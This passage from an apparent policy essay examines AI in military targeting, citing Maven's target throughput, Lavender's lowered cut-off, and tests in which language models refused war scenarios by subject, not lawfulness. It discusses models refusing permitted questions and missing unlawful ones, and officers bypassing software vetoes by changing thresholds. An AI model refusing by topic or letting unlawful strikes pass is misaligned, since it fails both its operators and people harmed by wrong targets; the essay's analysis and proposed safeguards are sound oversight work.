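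The case against these substitutes rests mostly on how armed forces use the time they save. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, and that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. Suppose that better software cuts the share of wrong targets from 5% to 2%. The number of wrong targets per day would fall from 50 to 20 if the pace stayed at 1,000 a day, but would rise to 100 at 5,000 a day.

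Software can also bypass the people who used to raise doubts. A direct route from sensor to commander is faster partly because it goes through fewer people who might object. Manson told Hendrix that Drew Cukor spent much of his effort at Maven trying to get around the intelligence side of the military and deliver AI straight to the officers who run operations. Cukor had good reasons, having seen slow and useless intelligence systems in Afghanistan. But intelligence staff were the ones who raised doubts about Talon Anvil's targets and about the building in Belgrade.

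Language models also refuse some requests, though so far for poor reasons. In Li and colleagues' test, the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while none of the nine models refused any set in the former Soviet Union, though the violence was similar. Their refusals depended more on the subject than on whether an attack was lawful. Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure, which is fair for a multiple-choice question about the rules. However, a developer who trains a model to refuse less may also remove the rare refusal that was right. An armed force choosing between two models would need to know how each responds to clearly unlawful orders, which ordinary questions about the rules won't show.

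A refusal by software is also easier to undo than a pilot's. A commander with a reluctant pilot has to find another one, and both pilots may later talk to an investigator or a reporter. With software, an officer can simply change a threshold, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender's cut-off. Forces that want automated vetoes to be hard to bypass could require a second officer to approve any such change, and keep a permanent record of who lowered the threshold, when, and which strikes followed.
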